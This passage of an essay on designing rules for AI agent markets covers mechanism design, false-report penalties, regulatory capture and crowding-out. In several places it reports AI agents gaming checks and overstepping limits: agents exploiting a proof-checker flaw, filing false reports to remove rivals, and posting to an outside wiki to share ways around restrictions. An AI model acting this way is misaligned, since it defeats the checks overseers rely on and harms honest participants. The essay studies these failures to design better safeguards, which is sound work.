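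Even that contest would leave out some of the difficulties of a real market. In both the Cournot experiment and POLIS, every agent the written rule was meant to govern had that rule in its prompt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that we can't assume this in an open ecosystem, or that an agent told to give up some of its own payoff will still do so under stronger optimisation. A single firm without the ban in its prompt might have taken advantage of a rival that obeyed it.

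The enforced rules also had an easier test. The program in the Cournot market had complete data on each firm's output, and no firm could hide its output, refuse to pay or return under another name. When enforcement depends on less reliable information, including false reports, agents may use it against their competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found this with simple enforcement schemes. The models were also much less capable than those in use by late 2026. A newer model might understand a vague ban better, but it might also find the gap in a badly designed safeguard more quickly.

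## Can a rule-maker write good rules without knowing what the agents know?

The right cap or charge depends on values and harms that the agents usually know better than the rule-maker. The rule-maker can't simply ask them, because agents may gain by exaggerating. If a platform gives free computing time to the agents that say they need it most, they will all exaggerate their needs. If it blocks activities based on how much harm other agents report, those agents will exaggerate the harm.

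Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested choices lead to a chosen outcome, even when people keep information to themselves. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* credits Leonid Hurwicz with starting the field and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson with developing it. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

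### Making honesty pay

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit William Vickrey with showing in 1961 that the right pricing rule makes honesty a bidder's best strategy whatever the others do. When a single item is for sale, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bid therefore affects whether the bidder wins, but not the price the winner pays. Bidding less than the item is worth to the bidder can't lower that price, and it risks losing the item when the price is below that worth.

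The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends this to other decisions. The rule-maker asks each agent how much it values each outcome, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose one agent wants to run a heavy computing job that would slow down two others, who report losses of 5 and 4. If the job runs, the rule-maker charges that agent 9.

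| Value of the job to its owner | Decision | Owner pays | Agent harmed by 5 pays | Agent harmed by 4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Goes ahead | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Blocked | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If the job is worth 12 to its owner, it goes ahead because the total harm to the others is 9. The owner pays 9 and keeps a gain of 3. The harmed agents pay nothing because the job would still have gone ahead if either of their reports had been left out.

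If the job is worth 7, the rule-maker blocks it, and each harmed agent's report changes the outcome. Without the agent harmed by 5, the job would have gone ahead and left the other two agents better off by a total of 7 − 4 = 3, so that agent pays 3. Likewise, the agent harmed by 4 pays 7 − 5 = 2.

No agent can gain by lying on its own. The owner must pay 9 to run its job, whatever value it claims. If the job is worth 12, claiming 20 changes nothing, and claiming 8 stops the job and forgoes a gain of 3. If the job is worth 7, claiming 10 lets the owner run it at a loss of 2. The agent harmed by 5 can stop the job worth 7 by paying 3, which is less than the harm it avoids. It could also stop the job worth 12 by claiming a harm above 8, but it would then pay 8 to avoid a harm of 5. The owner's payment is again Pigou's charge, but the rule-maker didn't have to know the harm in advance.

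### Where the payments go wrong

Agents would have a reason to exaggerate their harm if the owner's 9 were used to pay each one whatever it reported, although compensating them would seem fair. The agent harmed by 5 could claim 7 and make a profit of 2. If the other agent then claimed 6, the reported harm would total 13 and the rule-maker would block a worthwhile job.

The rule-maker could instead pay each harmed agent the most it could have claimed without stopping the job, which is 12 − 4 = 8 for one and 12 − 5 = 7 for the other. This keeps the agents honest, because an agent's report does not affect the size of its own payment. But the payments add up to 15 and the owner pays only 9, so the rule-maker has to cover the other 6.

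Without compensation, the rule-maker has money left over. It can't simply return this money to the agents, because a refund that depends on an agent's own report gives that agent a new reason to lie. When the job is worth 7, blocking it saves the agents a net loss of 2 but costs them 5 in payments. This leaves them worse off than with no rule, and the money is wasted unless somebody else can use it. Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, always balance its payments and make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others report.

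Agents can also lie together. If both harmed agents claim a harm of 13, either report alone would block the job worth 12, so neither report changes the outcome on its own and neither agent pays. One owner could do the same by registering a single agent under two names.

Auctions have a similar weakness. *Bidder collusion* (2006) shows that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can still end competition between them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Suppose two cartel members value an item at 100 and 80, and an outsider values it at 40. In a second-price auction, the first member bids 100, the second stays out, and the price is 40. The second member can't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to pay 100 to win. In a first-price auction, the first member would want to bid just over 40, and the second could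 profit by outbidding it. The second-price rule encourages honest bids but also protects the cartel, which is a serious drawback when agents already tend to collude.

### Deals that should happen but don't

Private information can also prevent a good deal between two agents. Suppose one agent has reserved a slot on a computer and another wants to buy it. The seller has a reason to overstate what the slot is worth to it, and the buyer has a reason to understate its own value for the slot. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining rule can meet four conditions at once: the slot is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, honesty is worthwhile for both agents, either agent can walk away, and no outside money is used.

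In their main example, rescaled here, each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best voluntary rule without a subsidy completes a sale only if the buyer values the slot at least 25 more than the seller does. Both sides can achieve this by naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the slot at 30 then asks for 45, and a buyer who values it at 50 offers about 42, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 20 in total.

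About 44% of worthwhile deals fail under this rule, but they are the least valuable, so the traders still capture 84% of the possible gains. With a fixed price of 50 that either side may refuse, they capture 75% without bargaining. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7 per pair of traders on average, as much as the deals themselves are worth per pair.

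Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that a fixed price makes truthful trade possible if the only aim is to complete every deal that both sides would accept at that price. They show that even this is impossible when traders exchange several units or several kinds of goods, as agents buying computing power, memory and data usually would.

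The theorem limits platform rules less than its name might suggest. It applies only when participation is voluntary. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that is efficient and needs no subsidy, but leaves some participants expecting to lose by taking part. A platform could make such a mechanism a condition of access, provided the agents had no better alternative. The loss of efficiency under voluntary participation also becomes small in markets with many buyers and sellers.

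### Why rules stay incomplete

Even a perfect mechanism covers only the problems the rule-maker thought of. In the computing example, somebody had to realise that the job would slow down two other agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to writing a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

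Contracts have such gaps because people cannot foresee everything, extra terms are expensive to write and enforce, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. People also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to fill them when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives designers give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled to hit targets and never finished the race.

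Rewarding everything measurable can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by Holmström and Milgrom (1991) about people who do several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A teacher paid for test scores will spend more time preparing students for tests and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better even though the scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a mechanic paid for each completed repair has a reason to tell customers they need repairs when they don't.

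The same applies to penalties. If a platform fines late deliveries but cannot check product claims, a seller's agent has a reason to neglect the accuracy of its claims in order to deliver on time. A smaller fine might improve service overall, but only if the agent already cares somewhat about accuracy, just as a fixed salary works only for a teacher who wants to teach well. An agent that cares only about money would neglect accuracy even without the fine. So where important conduct is hard to measure, gentler rules depend on the agent having some restraint of its own.

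Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar conclusion with an example from earlier AI-safety research. A robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room encounters a vase in its path. If its reward covers only the boxes, it knocks the vase over. A person paid per box would walk round the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts, employers and customs fill in the missing term. The person would expect to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed if they broke it.

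No simple rule about vases could replace this understanding. If the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients, most people would want the worker to ignore the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that aligned AI will need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions. They do not propose building one community's values into the machine. Their idea combines the two approaches, since institutions supply the norms but the agent has to apply them to itself.

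Language models have since become much better at the prediction part. In the insider-threat simulations described earlier, models acknowledged that they were breaking policy and did so anyway. Getting models to give a norm enough weight now looks harder than getting them to recognise it.

### Is one institution simpler than many aligned agents?

Pierucci and colleagues claim in their Cournot paper that institutions make alignment easier. Aligning many agents directly means shaping the hidden goals of each one, whereas an institution is a single object that people can read and revise. They call this the "Complexity Reduction Thesis", and suggest measuring the difficulty of alignment by the size of the governance graph, the number of settings and the work of enforcing it.

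Their experiment gives the claim some support, since a single graph with only five standings lowered the collusion score in every pairing of models. In their framework paper, Pierucci and colleagues write that regulators could inspect such a graph without access to the agents' code. They also expect that its structure could be reused for auctions or shared resources, with new detectors for each setting.

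But the detectors are probably the hardest part. Pierucci and colleagues set their thresholds by comparing the competitive equilibrium with monopoly, then refined them in pilot runs. To calculate the equilibrium, they needed to know each firm's costs. They had chosen those costs themselves, but a real firm might keep its costs secret.

Suppose each firm's costlier product costs $65 a unit instead of $50. Honest competitors would then make 56.7 units of their cheaper product and 6.7 of the other. A rule-maker that still believed the cost was $50 would give them the score for severe collusion. If it asked about costs first, firms that wanted to divide the market would have a reason to answer $65 even if the true cost were $50. Mechanism design starts from this problem, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out asymmetric information.

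Comparing one institution with many separate alignment problems is also misleading. A thousand agents may be copies of three models, so only three models need aligning, while one model may work in a thousand settings that each need their own detectors. A single institution also becomes harder to run as agents join. Two firms can form only one cartel, but twenty firms can form more than a million different ones. If the safest rule depends on the model, as in Chen's games, every new mix of agents may also need new tests.

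The claim is most plausible when many different agents share one setting and the harm is easy to measure, as with a limit on requests to a server. It is least plausible for a widely used model whose possible harms are varied and hard to observe. Pierucci and colleagues write that the limiting difficulty becomes finding and validating the right graph. That could be less work than aligning the agents, but their experiment didn't measure the work for either.

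### Searching for better rules

A rule-maker that cannot calculate the right rule might find it by trial and error in a simulation. *The AI Economist* (2020), an early attempt that began at the software company Salesforce, reported a tax policy that made a simulated economy 47% more equal and 11% less productive than it was without taxes.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a fuller version of *The AI Economist*, simulated four or ten workers who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Each worker learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible after tax without working too hard. At the same time, a planner learned to set tax rates that would improve the result for society. It could see the workers' trades but not their skills. The simulation collected the taxes automatically and shared the revenue equally, so the rules were fully enforced.

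In a very simple economy, the planner arrived at the same tax as a standard formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the more complex economy with four workers, the planner's taxes did better than the formula's by more than 8% on a measure of welfare and by more than 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the improvements were about 2% and 8.6%.

The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone when its tax rose, so the poorest workers who sold them earned less. High earners also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years, but the planner still did better than the formula.

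This search worked without knowing workers' skills, but it needed a simulation that could supply a billion training samples. When the planner aimed for welfare, its training score also depended on how burdensome each worker found effort, which no tax office can observe. Zheng and colleagues say that the results are not ready for real policy, and they could not give an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules. A platform for software agents has an advantage over a government because it can run simulations with the same models its customers use. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and again reported a better social outcome in simulation than Saez's formula produced.

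In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for written rules that people can read. Six language-model agents in two teams collected materials for building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could improve its chances of surviving by attacking or robbing others. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' constitution based on its results. The score, which had a maximum of 0.6, rewarded completed work and survival and penalised conflict.

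| Constitution | Score | Work completed | Conflict | Turns spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The constitutions were text in the agents' prompts and nothing enforced them, so the search was for better instructions. The Overseer was an environment-level rule that made sabotage worthwhile, but the search never changed it.

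The most important instruction in the winning constitution was to deposit any material the team needed before doing anything else. Agents told to be helpful and honest often spent their turn announcing what they had found instead. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific instructions work better than abstract principles, which fits the different results of the vague ban in the Cournot market and the detailed instruction in POLIS. The "Altruistic Helper" constitution, which encouraged kindness without setting a clear task, also did badly. It scored only 0.22 because its agents gave materials away instead of depositing them.

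Agents given "helpful, harmless and honest" already avoided conflict, so the search's gain over them came entirely from getting more work done. The search improved coordination but did not reduce extraction. The comparison with Claude's constitution was also uneven, because the search received scores after every attempt, while Claude's prompt described the game but not how Kumar and colleagues would score it.

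The exact scores are also somewhat uncertain. As the paper describes the game, the agents have at most 180 turns in total and gather one unit of material at a time, but completing 91% of the work would take about 273 units. All six agents ran on the same model and followed the same constitution, and Kumar and colleagues did not test what would happen if one of them ignored it and started stealing.

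## How do agents exploit, avoid or capture the rules?

Agents can exploit the gaps in any rule, and they can also use the rule itself to get ahead. For example, if a platform removes any agent that another agent reports, an agent can easily eliminate a competitor by filing a false report. Agents can also move their activity to where the rule doesn't apply, return under a new name after a penalty, or gain influence over whoever writes the rules.

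### False reports

In three simulated environments, Ye and Steinhardt studied agents that could report one another for breaking written rules, which were adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising policies. In one, between 16 and 64 agents wrote social media posts advertising different products, and each earned a point for every simulated user who liked its post best. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same question and simulated users picked the winner. In the third, between 4 and 20 agents fished a shared lake, where the fish stock would collapse if they took too much. An agent that lost its place earned nothing for the rest of the fifteen rounds.

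Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting competitors. They made others with prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to use reports as a weapon.

At first, every report removed its target automatically. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned misaligned agents filed many false reports, and compliant agents were removed almost as fast as misaligned ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to lie about competitors. Some of them, but no compliant agents, described reports in their written reasoning as a way to eliminate rivals. Adding competitors did not make false reports more frequent.

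In the fishing environment, the same misaligned agents mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt interpret this as strategic, because reporting the heaviest fishers protects the lake that every agent depends on, whereas an advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not. But a model trained on bad advice may also misjudge other agents' conduct, and mistakes are less likely when everyone can see each agent's catch. The written reasoning shows that some false reports were deliberate, but not how many. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less discriminating, and their false reports emptied most of the fishery within three rounds.

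### Why penalties for false reports must escalate

Ye and Steinhardt compared automatic removal with four other mechanisms, which all use a small language model to verify reports. The simplest removes a reported agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. There is no penalty for a false report, so the reporter can try again next round. If the verifier wrongly upheld one false report in twenty, an agent that filed one every round would have a better than even chance of getting an innocent agent removed by the end. A harsher version therefore removes the reporter when the verifier rejects its report.

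The other two mechanisms keep a record of each agent's reliability:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has upheld and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the verifier examines the target only when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but one with a lower reputation has to report the same target again or wait for others to report it.

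Suppose an agent files 20 true reports and 10 false ones. Its reputation is 22/33, the same as when it started, because two true reports cancel each false one. If each false report counts three times, its reputation falls to 22/53, or about 0.42. But the agent could avoid this drop by filing six true reports for every false one, and could keep lying as long as it found enough real violations to report.

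The escalating mechanism counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. Ten false reports count as 165, which reduces the agent's reputation to 22/188, or 0.12. The agent then has to report a target six times to trigger one check. The table shows how many true reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at 2/3.

| False reports | Equal weight | Triple weight | Escalating weight |
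|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

The number of true reports an agent can file is also limited, because each one removes its target. In a market of 32 agents, the most any agent can file is 31. These can cancel fifteen false reports with equal weight and five with triple weight, but only two with escalating weight.

Ye and Steinhardt tested the five mechanisms in twelve settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of misaligned agent. Their score compares how readily a mechanism removes rule-breakers with how readily it removes compliant agents, so removing agents at random would score 1.

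| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Verify each report | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Verify, and remove false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| Reputation, equal weight | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| Reputation, escalating weight | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

No mechanism won in every setting. The escalating mechanism came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never did badly. Removing false reporters won more often, mainly against agents whose prompts encouraged false reports, because those agents kept being removed. But among chatbots with fine-tuned rivals it did worse than chance, since honest agents were also removed when they or the verifier made a mistake. A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face should therefore prefer the escalating mechanism. Small differences in the scores mean little,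 because when Ye and Steinhardt ran one setting again with half as many repetitions, the same mechanism scored 3.40 instead of 2.76.

The escalating mechanism still depends on some trustworthy parties. Agents that report falsely lose influence, but they are removed only if other agents report them accurately. The verifier must also resist manipulation, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test whether it does. The score measures which agents were removed, not whether the remaining agents served users better.

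### Complaints that nobody read

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents could complain but not enforce anything. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. An automatic system checked each proof, and the first accepted proof of a statement closed it to the other agents. Accepted proofs went into a library that all the agents could read. Their prompt required genuine proofs and warned that the system would reject any attempt to get around the checks.

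In the first hour, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking system. Others learned about it from the library and from private messages, and within 27 minutes agents had used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and five more did so after holding back at first. Another 24 refused and raised the alarm, while 62 never noticed. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes why the five changed their minds. Some saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the warning in their prompt was a bluff. Others kept losing problems to agents that cheated with a fraction of the effort. Like Ostrom's villagers, these agents obeyed as long as they believed that others did.

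The agents that objected warned their peers, filed bug reports, suggested repairs and demanded that the organisers reopen the problems. One stopped work in protest. But none of them could remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and the organisers were not monitoring the complaints.

This case study covered one group of agents, so the proportions might be very different in another. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 did not use it despite the competition, which is fairly encouraging evidence of restraint. But the 14 that did use it took everything that was left. The checking system failed for much the same reason as the weaker guard in POLIS, because it enforced its rule reliably but checked the wrong thing.

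Letting the objectors remove cheats themselves would be risky, since Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents abused that power. A safer arrangement would let an agent with a good record freeze a disputed proof until somebody independent had examined it. According to Clark, the DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions and a way to resolve conflicts, both among Ostrom's design principles, but either approach needs someone reliable to read the complaints.

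### Moving out of reach

A rule that covers only some agents can shift harmful behaviour to the others without anyone breaking it. Suppose the rule-maker caps two of the four agents in the shared-resource example at 10 units each. If the other two still took 16 each, total use would fall from 64 to 52. But because the resource is now less crowded, they each raise their use to 20, so the total falls only to 60 and two-thirds of the reduction is lost.

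*Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese government programme that required about a thousand large industrial firms to save energy. Many of these firms belonged to conglomerates that also owned firms outside the programme. The researchers compared how regulated and unregulated firms changed over time. Regulated firms used less energy because they produced less, not because they became more efficient. Their unregulated sister firms expanded and replaced about 40% of the lost output, which substantially reduced the energy savings.

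AI agents can also shift their activity to a place nobody thought to watch. Clark describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the internet for a research task but not write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where researchers later counted 18,000 messages. The agents used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. When Anthropic removed the private channel from its pricing game, the agents coordinated through the public listings.

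The best response is to apply the rule to whoever controls the activity. Chen and colleagues estimate that regulators could have increased total energy savings by 10% by using public information about which firms belonged together. On a platform, the rule-maker could use the owner-level allowances described earlier or cap total use at the server itself. Owner-level allowances depend on honest ownership records. A server cap needs no information about owners, but they can still move work to another server. A rule can still be useful when some activity moves elsewhere. In China, more than half of the lost output did not reappear within the same conglomerate, although competitors may have replaced some of it.

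### Returning under a new name

Removal is a weak penalty if an agent can register again under a new name. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, removed agents could not return. If they could, the reputation formula would restart a known liar at 2/3, while an agent that kept its name after one false report would have only 1/3 under the escalating mechanism.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) uses a repeated game to analyse how cheats can escape punishment by changing their names. Each round, players meet at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Some players leave after every round, and the same number of new ones arrive. Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round.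 But if players can change names freely, a cheat can come back looking like an innocent newcomer.

Cooperation can survive even when players can change their names, if newcomers have to accept bad treatment at first. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway to earn a good record. If one player in ten leaves each round, veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A veteran that cheats another veteran and then changes its name gains 1 immediately, but it can expect to lose about 1 by starting again as a newcomer.

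These dues also apply to genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. The dues reduce the average payoff by about 5% when one player in ten leaves each round, and by about 14% when one in four does. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. The loss could be large for AI agents, since owners can create and retire them within an hour.

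An entry fee would also discourage name changes but, like the deposits discussed earlier, it may exclude poor newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick's best solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person therefore remains anonymous. Other players then have reason to distrust anyone without such an identifier, and newcomers who have one no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, not the agent. The system relies on the intermediary to issue only one identifier per owner, and on other people not to lend out their names.

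### When the rules serve the regulated

If the four sellers in the earlier market can persuade the platform to cap their sales at 10 units each, their combined profit rises from 1,024 to 1,600 without a secret cartel, while the buyers' gain falls from 2,048 to 800. If the platform takes a 10% commission, its income rises from 102 to 160, so it has a reason to agree. The sellers would also want the platform to refuse new licences, because a fifth seller with the same cap would reduce the price from 40 to 30 and each seller's profit from 400 to 300.

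Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. He expected an industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter, and often to prefer this to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every new competitor. By his account, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938. He also reported that truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, yet the number of licensed carriers had declined for decades while freight grew.

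Stigler also compared state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take business from railways. Limits were stricter where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best with trains over short distances. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore replace the train. But limits were looser where many farmers owned trucks, and limits on smaller trucks were looser where the roads were good. The railways were evidently only one of several influences, and protecting roads from damage is a legitimate public purpose.

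An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. In a discussion of the article, Conversable Economist (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that a rule can do good overall and still protect large firms. Testing requirements for new drugs, for example, may improve safety but are much harder for a small company to afford. The same could happen if AI agents needed an expensive safety certificate to enter a market.

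The best protection against capture is to give power to the people who would lose money from it. Stigler thought an informed public would have voted down America's oil import quotas, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year. A platform could give buyers a vote on its rules and publish enough information about prices and licences for them to vote well. This relies on buyers taking an interest, which is a lot to ask when each loses only a little.

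### Who guards the guardians?

Even a well-chosen rule needs honest enforcement. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) rejects the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. The definition requires only that no agent can gain by switching to another move within the rules. An agent deterred by the fine from taking an eleventh unit may still gain by tampering with the meter or bribing the inspector. Hurwicz calls the game that includes such illegal moves the "true game", and a rule works only if obeying it is the better choice in that game.

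The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and the question seems to lead to an endless chain of supervisors. An agent caught by an inspector and facing a fine of 900 would pay the inspector almost 900 to look away. The deterrence condition allows higher fines to make up for infrequent inspections, but higher fines also raise the bribes offenders will pay. If a supervisor has a one-in-three chance of discovering the bribe, the inspector must stand to lose at least 2,700 to be deterred from taking it. But an inspector who is caught would then pay the supervisor up to 2,700, so the temptation grows at every level.

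Hurwicz suggests several ways to end the chain of guards. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that puncture the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A program that blocks requests above a cap is similar, although somebody still controls its settings. Voters can act as the highest guards by dismissing officials who tolerate corruption. Officials may also expose corruption for selfish reasons. In one of his examples, members of an agency passed part of their bribes up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that advanced their own careers.

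Guards could also watch one another in a circle, with the first watching the third. This works if each guard reliably keeps the next one honest, but fails if they all agree to share bribes. Copies of one AI model might fail together, so models from different developers would make better guards. It would also help if people harmed by violations could inspect the guards' decisions.

Hurwicz also believed that some people enforce rules honestly because their ethics forbid corruption. He called them "intervenors" and thought they existed but were perhaps rare. A single intervenor in the circle could expose the other guards if it had the power to act on what it found. The 24 agents that objected in the DeepMind experiment had no such power.

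## Do outside rules weaken or strengthen an agent's own restraint?

Hurwicz's intervenors enforce rules because of their own ethics. Rules may change such motives, so a rule-maker can't assume that a new rule will simply add to the restraint agents already have. Economists say that a rule crowds out restraint if it makes people less willing to hold back of their own accord, and crowds it in if it makes them more willing.

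Crowding-out could make a sensible rule harmful. Suppose each of the four agents in the shared-resource example gives the others' payoffs half the weight of its own, and so takes 12.3 units. A charge of 15 per unit would reduce this to the optimal 10. But if the charge also made the agents stop caring about one another, each would take (80 − 15)/5 = 13 units, and the total payoff would fall from 1,515 without the charge to 1,456. The charge would then have to exceed about 18.5 to improve on having no charge, and be 30 to reach the optimum.

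### Late parents

The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a twenty-week study of parents collecting their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late collections. Then six centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

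| Average late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

After the day-care centres introduced the fine, lateness doubled and stayed high. The fine was small, roughly the cost of half an hour of babysitting, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would have reduced lateness. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern at ten centres. Lateness rose most among families that had often been late before the fine, so the fine may have done more to loosen restraint that was already weak than to corrupt the most punctual parents.

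A fine had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections of children from the town's 32 leisure centres fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced the fine. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the expense. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the drop, but a comparison of two years in one town can't show which of them mattered. Lateness was also rarer to begin with, at about 0.6% of collections compared with about 5% in Haifa.

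### A quota on firewood

The other main study, *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999), used a game about a shared resource, played by 112 Colombian villagers in groups of eight. Each villager chose how many months a year, up to eight, to spend gathering firewood, knowing that gathering it would damage the water supply they all used. The group did best if everyone chose one month. If everyone were selfish, each would choose six months and earn only 24% as much.

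After eight to eleven rounds, nine groups were allowed to talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five could not talk but were given a quota of one month. Each villager had a one-in-sixteen chance of being audited in any round, and an audited villager lost 100 points for every month over the quota. The average penalty was only 6.25 points for each month over the quota, too little to make a selfish player obey. In theory, it was still enough to lower a selfish player's choice from six months to five and raise earnings by 73%.

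Villagers who could talk cut their average choice from 4.39 months to 3.53, and their earnings rose from 370 points a round to 471. Under the quota, the average fell to 2.60 months in the first three rounds but rose to 4.13 in the last three, about where it had been before. Earnings fell from 403 points just before the quota to 366 in the last three rounds.

Cardenas and colleagues measured restraint as the gap between the months a villager chose to spend gathering and the number that would have earned that villager most. Under the penalty, the gap shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. Some of the drop was automatic, because the penalty lowered the number of months that earned most. But if the villagers' concern for one another had stayed the same, the penalty should have led them to gather less, and by the end they were not gathering less.

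The evidence that the quota left people worse off is more mixed. At 4.13 months, penalties would reduce a villager's earnings by about 20 points a round on average, roughly half of the total fall. One of the five groups became more restrained under the quota and earned 641 points a round at the end. In the other four, earnings fell from 373 points to 296, more than the average penalty can explain. Five groups are too few to estimate how often a quota would make a group more restrained.

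The study compares the effect of discussion with that of a weakly enforced rule, so it doesn't show the effect of a strictly enforced rule or of one the villagers had discussed. In Ostrom's experiments, groups did best when they talked and then chose their own fines. In *Crowding out Citizenship*, Ostrom (2000) objects to the assumption that outside authorities must solve every problem of this kind, because that assumption rests on a single model of rational behaviour that fits the evidence poorly.

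### Why a rule might change behaviour

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for why parents came late more often once they were fined, and only one involves morals. In that one, parents may at first have seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a kindness, which they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but to explain why it stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

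The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The original contract didn't mention any consequence of lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. They could infer from a fine of 10 shekels that nothing worse would happen, and withdrawing the fine didn't bring the fear back. Entirely selfish parents would behave this way too. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, so the study is weaker evidence of crowding-out than readers might expect from its fame.

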